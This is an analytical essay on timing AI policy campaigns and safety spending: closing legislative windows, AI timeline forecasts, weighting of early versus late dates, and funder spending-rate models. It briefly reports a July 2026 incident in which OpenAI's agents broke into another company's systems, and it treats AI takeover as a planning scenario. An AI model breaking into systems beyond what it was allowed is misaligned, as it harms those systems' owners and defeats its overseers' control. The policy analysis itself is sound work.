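To estimate when technical change will close a window, people usually start from AI timelines. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that if AI kept improving with computing power as it had for a decade, another year or two would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter." NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) reports that Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in September that many researchers expected superintelligence within a few years, compared with earlier forecasts of 30 to 50 years.

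Forecasts depend on the question asked as well as on the forecaster. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The forecast did not reach 50% for machines being able to take over every occupation until 2116. Rapid progress has since dated the survey, but a gap of almost 70 years between two such similar questions is a reason to check how a forecast defines its milestone before using the date. An organization that plans around the wrong milestone could misjudge how much time it has by more than the length of a campaign.

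A new capability closes the window for a policy measure only if it defeats that measure, so the date it arrives isn't a deadline for every policy. Lehane, for example, supports a California bill that would make suppliers of synthetic DNA follow federal screening standards. Screening can still stop someone who has a dangerous model but needs to buy the physical material.

| Measure | What would defeat it | Effect of open models catching up |
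|---|---|---|
| A few laboratories monitor their customers | People can get the same capability elsewhere | Removes most of the measure's value for that capability |
| Auditors test each new model before release | The most capable models come from developers outside the law's reach | Small while the covered developers stay ahead |
| An agency can order a shutdown | Copies run on computers the developer doesn't control | The order can't reach those copies |
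| Suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA | People can make DNA without those suppliers | Small, and screening may become more important |

The first row depends on the lag between the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer, and the best open ones. In 2024 Ben Cottier and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. That estimate is too old to use now, but it shows how much the lag varies with the capability measured.

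Suppose forecasters expect a closed model that could carry out serious cyberattacks in July 2027, and open models are a year behind. A law that makes laboratories monitor their customers would be useful from July 2027 until July 2028. If the law takes 18 months to draft, pass and put into effect, its supporters would have to start by January 2026 to cover the whole year. If they start in January 2027, it takes effect in July 2028, when open models can carry out the same attacks without a laboratory monitoring their users.

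A lag of 5 months moves the last start date earlier, to June 2026, and a lag of 22 months moves it later, to November 2027. The lag alone can shift the deadline by 17 months, even if everyone agrees on when the first dangerous model will arrive. Someone who treated the capability date as the deadline would miss both the lag, which can make the deadline later, and the lead time, which makes it earlier.

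### What happened to four stated deadlines

In October 2024, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within eighteen months, because the window for preventing risks before they appeared was closing fast. By the end of that period, in April 2026, California and New York had passed laws on the most capable models, but Congress hadn't. Anthropic had expected this and suggested state laws as a backstop in case Congress was too slow.

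In Anthropic's sense, the window would close if the dangers arrived before the rules did. The company's forecast was roughly right for cyberattacks. Amodei wrote that Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models, had shown in 2026 that the most advanced systems posed real risks to cybersecurity, and OpenAI's incident followed in July. For biological weapons, he wrote only that serious risks might soon follow. Amodei runs Anthropic, so his account shouldn't be the only evidence for its forecast, but the July incident involved a competitor.

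The political window, meanwhile, widened. Amodei now wants mandatory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models. He argues that such measures would have been hard to design well in 2024, when nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take. An organization that believed April 2026 was the last chance to pass a law would have been wrong, and might have used all its resources on a worse bill.

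In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) wrote that he thought a window was already closing. In his account, the attention ChatGPT attracted in late 2022 had led safety advocates to attempt more than the politics would support, and their efforts had created organized opposition. He expected other windows later, when the risks were more concrete.

Leicht's first window never fully closed, if closing means that legislatures stop passing AI rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, counted 131 state AI bills enacted in 2025, though few concern the most capable models. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. But existing rules did weaken, as Leicht had feared. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with one that mostly requires companies to give notice. The Electronic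 Privacy Information Center, which campaigns for stronger rules, says the change removed many safety and testing requirements. Leicht's prediction about later windows has been more accurate, since members of Congress were drafting bills within days of the July incident.

Lehane set two deadlines in his September 2026 statement for OpenAI. The first was the end of the congressional session. By 2 December, Congress still hadn't passed a national AI law, and only a few weeks of its term remained. The newly elected Congress may be more interested in AI. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety and innovation.

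Lehane gave no date for his other deadline, when AI gets ahead of the institutions that govern it, and he didn't say how to tell when it has passed. Some people would say it passed in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Others would wait to say so until AI caused harm that no agency could contain.

Hinton's deadline is easier to date. He briefed members of Congress behind closed doors on 16 September, according to Fourlis (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Asked how long they had to act, he said "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." He said he was concerned that AI had begun to design better AI and would get out of control unless people slowed it down. The window would therefore close when people lost control of AI, or at least the ability to slow it, which on his estimate would happen by about the end of 2027. Less than three months have passed, so it is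 too early to score the forecast. It would be more convincing if Hinton had explained why Congress has only one year to act if superintelligence is "a few years" away. Lead time could explain the difference, if a law takes a year or two to pass and put into effect.

Four deadlines are too few to calculate a success rate. But in the two cases old enough to judge, legislators kept acting after the supposed closing date, and some of the technical or legal losses people had warned about did occur. An announced deadline may therefore be better evidence that waiting will cause losses than that the chance to legislate will disappear.

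### Who gains from announcing a closing window

Advocates have a reason to say that time is short, because legislators put off whatever can wait and donors give more readily to urgent campaigns. Companies that want a law also have reasons to say it. Anthropic described its voluntary safety policy as a prototype for regulation, and a company that already follows something close to the proposed rules would pay less to comply than most of its rivals. OpenAI's argument that Congress shouldn't wait for a perfect law makes it easier to pass a modest one before support builds for something stricter.

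Opponents of regulation can also use urgency. When the White House proposed a light national standard in March 2026, CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, said the proposal underscored the urgency of advancing American leadership in AI. CCIA's chief economist had estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI. Opponents also have an incentive, which advocates don't share, to say that the window has already closed, because a bill's supporters may give up if they believe it.

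A warning from someone with these incentives may still be true, but it would probably have come either way, so it should change the forecast less. Suppose an organization puts the chance that a window will close within a year at 40%. It thinks an advocate would announce a closing window 90% of the time when one was really closing and 70% of the time when it wasn't. The announcement should raise the organization's estimate only to 46%. If the warning came instead from someone with a reason to deny that the window was closing, who would give the warning 60% of the time when it was true and 10% of the time when it was false, the estimate should rise to 80%.

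People's actions are harder to dismiss when they go against their own interests. In September, OpenAI endorsed California bills that it had previously declined to support, which suggests that its view of the risks had changed, although this is little help in estimating when the window will close. Leicht's essay is useful for a similar reason. He took the risks seriously, yet wrote that some advocates had overstated to officials how urgent the threat of AI-assisted biological weapons was, and lost credibility when the evidence turned out weaker. The risk of losing credibility is a reason for groups that expect to lobby for many years to be careful, but it matters less to a group that believes this is the last window.

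Several warnings may also count as only one piece of evidence. Lehane's statement and Hinton's briefing came a week apart. The next day Carson (2026), in *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow*, urged Congress to listen to AI developers "before it's too late." All three came in the same burst of concern, and Carson relied partly on warnings from the companies. An organization that raised its estimate separately for each would count much of the same information three times.

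### Turning the pieces into a distribution

An organization can combine these inputs in six steps:

1. Name the measure, the legislature that would adopt it and the event that would count as closing.
2. Write down the fixed dates, such as the end of a term.
3. For every other cause, estimate the chance that it will not have closed the window after 6, 12, 18 and 24 months. Start from past cases and then adjust for what is different now.
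4. Multiply the chances for each date. If the causes tend to strike together, the window is more likely to be open than this product suggests, because some futures contain several closings and others none.
5. Ask whether the answers would change if the rule were known to be good, since that is the case in which a closed window matters.
6. Only then look at deadlines that other people have announced, and adjust for their incentives.

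Suppose the organization with the audit rule proposes it in a state whose legislature begins a two-year term in January 2027. The organization expects supporters to lose interest or influence at a constant hazard of 0.3 per year. It also sees a small but rising chance that technical change will make the audits useless, and it allows for a federal law that would displace them. For simplicity, it treats the three causes as independent.

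| Months from now | Political support survives | Audits still useful | No federal law displaces them | Window still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 86% | 98% | 97% | 82% |
| 12 | 74% | 95% | 90% | 63% |
| 18 | 64% | 88% | 85% | 48% |
| 24 | 55% | 80% | 80% | 35%, until the term ends |

The differences between the rows give the chance that the window closes in each half-year, which is 18% for the first and second, 16% for the third and 13% for the fourth. There is a 35% chance that the window lasts until the end of the term, so the last day is the most likely single closing date. The median is about 17 months.

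If the campaign needs six months to pass the rule, starting now gives an 82% chance that the window stays open long enough, and starting in a year gives 48%. The closing probability for the decision is therefore (82 − 48)/82, or about 42%. That is above the original break-even value of 34%, so the organization should act now. If the campaign needed 15 months and started in a year, it would finish after the term ended, and the organization would have to rely on the next legislature.

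The organization should also check which of its guesses most affects the decision. If the hazard of losing political support were 0.15 instead of 0.3, the closing probability would fall to 32%, and waiting would be slightly better. Removing the technical risk would lower it only to 35%, which still favors acting now, so this organization would learn more from a month of talking to legislators than from a better AI timeline.

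## Which closing dates to plan for and how fast to spend

An organization that has estimated several dates when its window might close still has to choose which ones to prepare for. To use a window that closes in 18 months, it needs a finished bill and staff who already know the legislators. If the window will stay open for eight years, the organization can train its staff first and ask for a better bill. Few organizations can afford to prepare well for both, and even those that can have to decide how much of their money to spend this year.

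### Probability times leverage

The weight a possible closing date deserves in planning is its probability times how much difference the organization's work would make if the window closed then. A less likely date can therefore deserve more preparation than the most likely one.

Suppose an organization that wants mandatory audits can spend the next year on one of two plans. In the fast plan, it finishes a simple bill and lobbies for it immediately. In the slow plan, it trains auditors and legislative staff who could support a stronger bill in a few years. The table shows how many percentage points each plan would add to the chance that a good audit rule takes effect.

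| When the window closes | Chance | Added by the fast plan | Added by the slow plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within two years | 25% | 12 | 0 |
| In two to six years | 45% | 3 | 6 |
| After six years | 30% | 1 | 3 |

On average, the fast plan adds 4.65 points and the slow plan adds 3.6. Each scenario's weight is its probability multiplied by the points that the best plan for it adds. An early closing is the least likely of the three scenarios, but the best plan for it adds 12 points, so its weight is 0.25 × 12, or 3.0 (45% of the total). The middle scenario has a weight of 2.7 (41%) and the late one 0.9 (14%).

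The fast plan is better only because it keeps part of its value if the window stays open longer. If the simple bill were useless after two years, the fast plan would be worth 3.0 points and the organization should choose the slow plan.

A larger organization can divide its staff between scenarios. This makes sense because the first few people on a plan usually do the most valuable work. If the twentieth person added as much as the first, everyone should work on the same plan. If returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of effort adds the same amount, the last hour spent on a scenario is worth the scenario's weight divided by the hours already spent on it. The best split makes that value equal across scenarios, which means dividing hours in proportion to the weights.

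### Weighting the years before 2029

In June 2026, Levin applied this kind of weighting to AI timelines in *Timelines to what?*, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder of AI safety work. Levin argues that planners should ask when people will make the most important decisions about AI, many of which will come after the capability milestones whose dates forecasters usually try to predict.

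Levin relies on Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, for the timing of those decisions. Greenblatt's forecasts imply roughly a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by September 2028, and a 50% chance by March 2031. Yet he places only about 15% of the importance of all decisions before 2029. Levin multiplies each period's share of importance by a rough estimate of leverage, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

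| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage multiplier | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

His example is someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make each later year of work 40% more useful through 2036. If transformative AI were certain to arrive at the end of 2033, the two options would tie, since five years at 140% are worth the same as seven ordinary ones. Measured by decision importance, the degree scores slightly higher, 63 points to 60. After the adjustment for leverage, going straight to work scores higher, 87 to 61.

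Levin says the multipliers may be totally wrong. He adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and he thinks the arguments for larger ratios are about as good as those for smaller ones. He isn't sure that the AI safety field as a whole should change how it divides its effort. He also doesn't advise everyone against a master's degree, which would still be useful if AI took longer to develop.

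Going straight to work is the better option for the student if the multiplier for the years before 2029 is anything above 1.2. The 44% is more sensitive to the multiplier. It falls to 34% if the early multiplier is 2 instead of 3, and to 15% if leverage is the same in every period. It is also an average over many kinds of work, some of which can't affect decisions made before 2029, such as a licensing campaign that starts now and takes four years.

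### Arguments for early and late dates

In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney sets out the main reasons for planning around an early or a late arrival of advanced AI. One reason to favor early dates is that few people work on AI safety today, so each of them matters more if AI arrives soon. A late arrival gives governments and other funders time to join in. Early scenarios are also easier to predict. The companies, techniques and officials that would matter in 2028 are probably familiar ones, but an advocate planning for 2040 can't know which country will lead.

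Delaney adds that it is easier to switch from planning for early dates to planning for late ones than the reverse. If 2029 passes uneventfully, people can start preparing for 2040, but nobody can go back and prepare for 2028. This argument is strong for work that loses nothing by starting later, such as drafting detailed rules for a technology that doesn't exist yet, but weak for work whose steps must follow one another over many years. Delaney's example is community building, which people can't rush at the end.

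In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor set out the case for planning for later dates. They note that the effective altruism community, which supports much of the work on AI risk, has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. If that continued, it would have two to six times its 2027 resources by 2035. Researchers would also understand the problem better, since some ideas they now consider important, such as the danger of AI-enabled coups, have received serious public analysis only in the last few years. But leverage wouldn't grow as much as resources, because other people would also be spending more on the problem by then.

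Politics can also be a reason to plan for later dates. Delaney mentions advocates who think the present US administration is unusually unlikely to adopt AI safety rules, and who might therefore do better to prepare for the next one.

The choice also depends on how dangerous someone thinks AI is. Suppose that preparation raises the chance of a good outcome along an S-shaped curve. Extra effort then helps most when the odds are even, and little when success is hopeless or almost assured. On the usual version of this curve, a little more effort raises the chance of success, s, by an amount proportional to s(1 − s). The next table applies this to two people with the same timelines. Each scenario's weight is its probability times s(1 − s), divided by the sum of those products across all scenarios.

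| When AI arrives | Probability | Optimist's chance of success | Optimist's weight | Pessimist's chance of success | Pessimist's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 60% | 47% | 1% | 2% |
| Middle | 50% | 90% | 44% | 5% | 27% |
| Late | 30% | 97% | 9% | 30% | 71% |

For the optimist, the overall risk is about 14%, and more than half of it comes from the early scenario, so that person should concentrate on early dates. The pessimist expects an early arrival to go badly whatever anyone does, so effort is better spent where success is still possible. They already share the same forecast of when AI will arrive, so a better forecast wouldn't settle their disagreement.

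Delaney finds the case for early dates slightly stronger and suggests that people plan around the 30th percentile of their timelines, the date by which they see a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. On Greenblatt's numbers, that is around early 2029. Someone who expects AI much later would get a later date, so people would still disagree about when to plan for, but each would plan for a date earlier than their median estimate. Delaney calls the rule very simplistic and says that in theory people should weigh their impact across every possible date.

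### What success would be worth at each date

So far, we have assumed that success is equally valuable whenever it comes. MacAskill and Taylor drop that assumption and compare three scenarios, in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For each, they ask how good the future would be if people avoided an AI takeover. The benefit of reducing takeover risk is the size of the reduction times the value of the future it makes possible.

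They estimate that value as the product of four probabilities. Each applies only if the conditions above it in the table hold.

| Condition | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly all resources | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a pandemic or great-power war | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
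| Enough people start with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can bargain with people who disagree | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Published value of the future | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Both give the highest value to 2035. In the 2027 scenario, AI improves so suddenly that one company or government may seize power before anyone can stop it. In the 2045 scenario, China is more likely to lead, and they think an extreme concentration of power is more likely under Chinese leadership. MacAskill puts the chance that the United States beats China in the race at 95% for 2027, 80% for 2035 and 50% for 2045.

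The value of the 2035 future is 1.29 times that of the 2027 future in Taylor's estimates and 1.54 times in MacAskill's, which they summarize as 30% to 50% higher. Compared with 2045, it is 93% higher for Taylor and 58% higher for MacAskill. (Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, not the published 0.14, which would reduce her 93% to about 75%.)

If the 2027 and 2035 scenarios are equally likely, someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should prefer to work on the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce it there by more than about 1.3 points on Taylor's figures, or 1.5 on MacAskill's. If 2035 is three times as likely as 2027, they would need to reduce risk in the 2027 scenario by roughly four to five points.

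MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once plausibly pass the test in its simple form. If AI arrives soon, the field will be short of capable people, and there won't be time to train more. But funders couldn't usefully spend tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2027, because new organizations take time to build. A later date would let funders expand gradually, and for a while they might be able to use AI systems for safety research, which would be easier to scale up than hiring people. MacAskill and Taylor therefore advise funders who want to prevent a takeover to plan for scenarios closer to 2035.

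Their advice is different for work to improve the future if there is no AI takeover, such as preventing coups. That work matters only if a takeover is avoided, which they think is more likely if AI arrives late, so they tentatively recommend planning for dates around 2045.

MacAskill and Taylor acknowledge that the table rests on guesses, and that they might have ranked the dates differently with a slightly different model or on another day. MacAskill's estimate of the chance that enough people have good enough values is less than a third of Taylor's. This matters less than it seems, because a disagreement that applies equally to every date cancels out when they compare dates. Their more durable point is that a large reduction in one risk can be worth less than a small one if other dangers are likely to spoil the result anyway.

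### Planning for a wide range of dates

In March 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that people shouldn't commit to either short or long timelines. Well-informed experts disagree by decades, and most are unsure of their own forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is known for expecting advanced AI soon. His most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually every cognitive task is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will exist by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to beyond 2050.

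Ord's own distribution is broader. He forecasts when AI will double the rate of scientific and technological progress and be able to take over the world if its goals conflict with ours. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

He still supports hedging against an early arrival, when people would be least prepared, by giving early dates somewhat more effort than their probability alone would justify. He thinks governments and universities do far too little of this. The people already working on AI safety may do too much, to the point of betting on an early date, though he says he can't see enough of their work to be sure.

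Power may also have changed hands before a late arrival. By 2035 the United States will have had two more presidential elections, and other companies may lead the industry. Ord advises people who take a late arrival seriously to compromise less with those who currently hold power, and to avoid claims that would damage their own credibility if nothing dramatic happened for ten years.

Ord thinks projects that need five or more years are underrated. His example is a book, which takes about five years to have much effect, including the time to plan, write and publish it and for people to read it. He sees about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would have if it were certain to come in time. He once thought there was no time left to write another, and now considers that a mistake.

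The 80% holds only if work has the same leverage at every date, and Ord agrees that neglectedness makes work more valuable now. Suppose leverage is three times as high if AI arrives within five years. The first five years then have a weight of 0.6 (0.2 × 3) and later years have 0.8, so the book keeps 57% of its value (0.8 / 1.4). It has to be at least 1.75 times as good as a project that uses the same resources and has its effect at once, compared with 1.25 times without the adjustment. Ord estimates that if someone's best option takes five to ten years, it would still be the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines, because people's best option is often several times better than their second best.

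In a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord also warns against choosing the plan that minimizes regret instead of the one that does the most good. The fast and slow plans for the audit rule show how the two goals can conflict. An organization that chose the slow plan would miss 12 points if the window closed early, while with the fast plan it would miss at most 3. If it wanted only to limit its worst regret, it would choose the fast plan even if the chance of an early closing were 5%. But at that chance, with the remaining probability divided in the original proportions, the slow plan would be worth almost twice as much as the fast one.

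Whether a changed forecast matters depends on how close the alternatives are in value, though *Enough about AI timelines* argues that most changes in timelines don't matter to anyone with a strong intervention. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the estimated chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 rises from about 15% to a little under 30%. An organization that made the same change to its estimated chance of an early closing would switch from the slow audit plan to the fast one, because the two are equally good at about 18%. If the slow plan were three times as effective as in the table, the break-even would be about 50%, and the organization would keep the slow plan.

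### How quickly to spend the money

Money an organization doesn't spend this year can earn a return and pay for a larger campaign later, if the window is still open. In a simple model, each year's spending has logarithmic returns and counts only while the window is open. Suppose savings earn a return r and the window closes at a constant hazard rate λ. Waiting increases the money at rate r, but the chance that the window is still open falls at rate λ, so spending should grow at r − λ. If the organization spends a constant share s of its money each year, its savings and spending both grow at r − s. This equals r − λ only when s = λ, so the organization should spend a share λ of its remaining money each year.

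An organization facing a hazard of 0.1 should therefore spend at a rate of 10% a year, and one facing a hazard of 0.5 at a rate of 50%, whatever its savings earn. For other beliefs about the closing date, the initial rate is one divided by the average number of years the organization expects the window to last. If the hazard is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, the window lasts about 5.6 years on average, so the initial rate is 18%. An organization that used the average hazard of 0.5 instead would spend almost three times as fast.

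This rule assumes that every dollar buys some progress. Real campaigns may achieve nothing until they reach a certain size, and staff and political contacts lose value if nobody maintains them. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, include both complications. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) Their model has six parts:

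1. A single funder controls all the money available for AI safety and decides each year how much to spend on research and on influence. The rest earns a return, initially 20% a year and eventually 8.5%.
2. Research is the knowledge and skill needed to make AGI safe. Doubling a year's spending produces only about 1.23 times as much new research, and old research loses 3% of its value a year.
3. Influence is control over how companies develop AI, whether through laws or personal contacts. It has a half-life of under three years. It also becomes more expensive as competitors arrive, until a dollar buys a fiftieth of what it bought in 2015.
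4. Research and influence combine into preparedness. Neither can fully replace the other, so a funder with plenty of research and no influence is poorly prepared.
5. The chance of success is an S-shaped function of preparedness. In the middle case, it would have been 10% if AGI had arrived in 2022.
6. There may be a fire alarm, meaning a reliable warning that AGI is a known number of months away. The funder can then spend some of its savings at the last minute.

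The best schedule maximizes

U = ∫ p(t) Q(t) e^(−dt) dt,

where p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t, Q(t) is the chance of success if it does, and d is a yearly discount of 2%, mostly for other disasters that might happen first. Cook and Corlouer solve this numerically for three levels of difficulty and three median arrival dates. The table gives the average share of its money that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. Where their text gives different figures for the same case, the table shows a range.

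| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

They estimated that the AI safety community was spending at most 3% a year. With medium difficulty and a median of 2040, the best schedule did about 15% better than spending 4% a year indefinitely.

The S-shaped curve explains why difficulty has opposite effects in the first and last columns. When the problem is hard and AGI is near, the funder has to spend quickly to reach the steep part of the curve, where preparation makes a real difference. When AGI is far away, the funder can save for longer and reach that part later with more money. A funder with a small budget saves for the same reason.

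A short fire alarm, in which the funder spends 10% of its money over six months, raises U by 36% compared with having no alarm. A long one, in which it spends 20% over a year, raises U by 56%. Because the long alarm involves more spending as well as more time, the comparison doesn't show how much of the extra gain comes from each. It is also unclear whether the prospect of an alarm should raise or lower earlier spending. The best early rate rises in the main results, but in an extension a month later Cook expected it to fall. Real warnings are also less exact, and OpenAI's incident in July 2026 alarmed legislators without showing anyone how long they had to act.

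That extension replaced the single guesses with ranges. The best constant spending rate was 4% to 6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterward. These rates are much lower than those for an early arrival in the main results, because one plan has to work reasonably well in many futures. Cook called the results preliminary, since they used few random samples.

The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook sometimes spent no more than five minutes on one. It leaves out safety research that other people pay for, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness. For AI policy, it may matter more that spending can't delay AGI in the model, so a law that slowed development would have no value beyond its contribution to influence.

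In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, Dickens reaches much lower spending rates with a simpler model. In the model, a group of donors decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research. Nobody knows how much research is needed or when AGI will arrive, and if the research isn't finished in time, everyone dies. If the median arrival date is 2050, spending should peak at about 3% a year. If the median is only ten years away, the donors should spend 5% a year in the first decade and 1% to 2% afterward if AGI hasn't arrived.

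In Dickens's model, money left over after advanced AI arrives safely still does good, so the donors have a reason to keep some. An earlier draft left this out, and under some conditions the donors spent everything at a certain point. Dickens also assumes that donors can turn any amount of money into research instantly, so they lose little by holding back. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a rushed program wastes money because each year's spending has diminishing returns. A foundation that could give its unspent money to another good cause is closer to Dickens's donors, who also have a use for leftover money. A group that raised money for a single bill is closer to Cook and Corlouer's funder.

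Both models are now mainly of historical interest, and some of their inputs have changed a great deal. Cook and Corlouer based their $4 billion budget partly on the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, which made up more than half of the wealth they counted. His company, FTX, collapsed the following month. When they tested the effect of halving the budget, U fell by 31%. Available funding may have grown since then. MacAskill and Taylor expect the AI safety community to be fairly rich from its investments in AI companies if AI arrives soon.

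Timelines have changed too. A median of 2030 was eight years away when Cook and Corlouer wrote. Greenblatt's median of March 2031 is now just over four years away, so someone who accepts his forecast can't take a spending rate directly from the first column and would probably need to spend faster. Ord's median is about twelve years away, between their first two columns.

AI might make it better to save. Cook and Corlouer assumed that money would buy very little extra research after a fire alarm, because few people would have the skills or access to do it. If a funder could instead use thousands of capable AI systems as researchers in the final year, money kept until then would be worth much more. But the funder would have to be able to spend it quickly, and the companies that owned those systems would have to sell enough access to them.

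Later work doesn't directly update the older spending rates. Levin and, separately, MacAskill and Taylor weigh one date against another but don't calculate a yearly budget. Gan's 2026 model of safety pauses does produce a schedule, but for a laboratory's computing power. Until someone fits a spending model to current inputs, the older results are better for checking whether to spend faster or slower than for setting a percentage.

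### Dividing the work

People who agree about every probability may still need to plan for different dates. Suppose that in a year, a former congressional aide could do 10 units of useful work for an early window or 6 for a late one, and a graduate student could do 1 or 5. If both divide their time equally between the windows, together they produce 5.5 units for each. If the aide works only on the early window and the student only on the late one, they produce 10 and 5.

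The same reasoning applies to whole fields of work.

| Person or activity | Dates to plan for | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at leading AI companies and in key government posts | Very early | Delaney |
| US federal policy work | Nearly all dates | Delaney |
| Policy work in China and middle powers | Middle and late | Delaney |
| Candidates for state office or junior national office | 2035 or 2045 | MacAskill and Taylor |
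| Funders trying to prevent an AI takeover | Around 2035 | MacAskill and Taylor |
| Founding a research field or an organization | Five or more years away | Ord |

Another difference between labor and money is that an organization can invest money it doesn't need this year but can't store a lobbyist's unused time. It can use that time to train other people, which is closer to investing. Dickens tries this in a version of the model where labor replaces money. In that version, if the field has 1% of the labor it needs, training increases the supply by 20% a year, and the median closing date is 2050, the best plan is to do nothing but build capacity until 2050. An earlier date leaves less time for the trainees' work to make up for the time spent training them.

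A funder choosing what to support next also has to know how the field already divides its resources between early and later years. Under Levin's 44% weight for the years before 2029 and an assumption of logarithmic returns, if the field already puts 70% of its resources into those years, the next dollar does about three times as much good when spent on later dates. If the field puts only 20% there, the early years have about the same threefold advantage. Delaney suggests measuring the current division. Without that measurement, a funder could accept all of Levin's multipliers and still move its money in the wrong direction.

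## Acting now in ways that keep later choices open

The organization with the audit rule can change the rule's text as well as choose when to push for it. The rule could expire after three years unless legislators renew it, or take effect only if tests find a particular danger. Provisions like these can make acting early much less risky, though they can also weaken a good rule.

### What it is worth to be able to undo a rule

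If legislators would repeal a bad audit rule soon enough to limit the loss to 20 points, acting now is worth 64 points, compared with 46 for a permanent rule. Acting now is then better than waiting if the chance of the window closing is above about 9%, rather than 34% for a permanent rule.

That assumes a year of study would expose every bad rule. If it would expose only half of them, the break-even falls below 5%. If the delay also reduces the value of a good rule by 10 points, waiting is worth at most 60 points, and the organization should act now however long the window is likely to stay open.

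The organization can therefore make some concessions in exchange for reversibility. Even if they cut the benefit of a good rule from 100 points to about 74, the organization would do as well as with the permanent rule.

Reversibility lowers the break-even probability, while other steps change the chance of success that the organization compares with that threshold. A shorter lead time helps any campaign finish before the window closes, but if the organization needs a year of preparation to shorten it, only a delayed campaign benefits, and waiting looks better. Steps that keep the window open longer also make waiting safer. For example, preventing the theft of powerful models preserves the chance to regulate them later, so even someone who thinks the audit bill should wait has a reason to support better security now.

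Legal scholars have studied the same choice from the legislature's side. *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* (Parisi, Fon and Ghei, 2001) compares passing a law to investing in a productive asset. Legislators can't recover the cost of making the law, they don't know how well it will work, and they can usually postpone it. According to Fagan and Khan's summary, the model favors delay when lawmaking costs are sunk, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the rule's value is growing, and its immediate benefits are small. The environment for AI law is probably not becoming more certain, since each year brings new capabilities along with new evidence.

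Repealing a law ends the harm it does, but it doesn't recover the months spent drafting it or the favors supporters called in to pass it. The figure of 64 points leaves out these losses, which matter most to an organization that can win only one fight. But passing a law early can also teach legislators something, and Parisi and colleagues extend their model to cover such cases. Auditors who have spent a year examining ten models will probably know more about which tests work than a committee that has spent that year holding hearings.

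### Sunset and review clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a stated date unless the legislature renews it. Gersen notes in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that such laws make up a significant part of the legislative docket and have a long history in the United States and elsewhere. Some last much longer than planned. Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002 as a three-year measure and had extended it four times by 2019. A review clause is weaker because it only requires someone to report on the law by a certain date, and the law continues regardless of the findings.

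A law with a sunset clause expires unless its supporters win a majority to keep it, so opponents don't need a majority to repeal it. That helps if the rule turns out to be bad, but supporters of a good rule have to find a second open window.

Suppose a quarter of the audit rule's effects, good or bad, come before it expires, and the rest come only if it is renewed. The table compares passing this expiring rule now with waiting a year and then passing a permanent rule that the organization knows to be good.

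| Chance that legislators renew a good rule | Chance that they renew a bad rule | Value of acting now | Break-even closing probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 64 | 9% |
| 80% | 0% | 53.5 | 24% |
| 90% | 50% | 50 | 29% |
| 80% | 80% | 39 | 44% |

In the bottom row, legislators can't tell good rules from bad ones, and the clause leaves the organization worse off than a permanent rule, which is worth 46 points. The rule is probably good, and a good rule is worth a lot, so raising the chance that a good rule lapses by one percentage point cancels out the benefit of raising the chance that a bad one lapses by about three percentage points.

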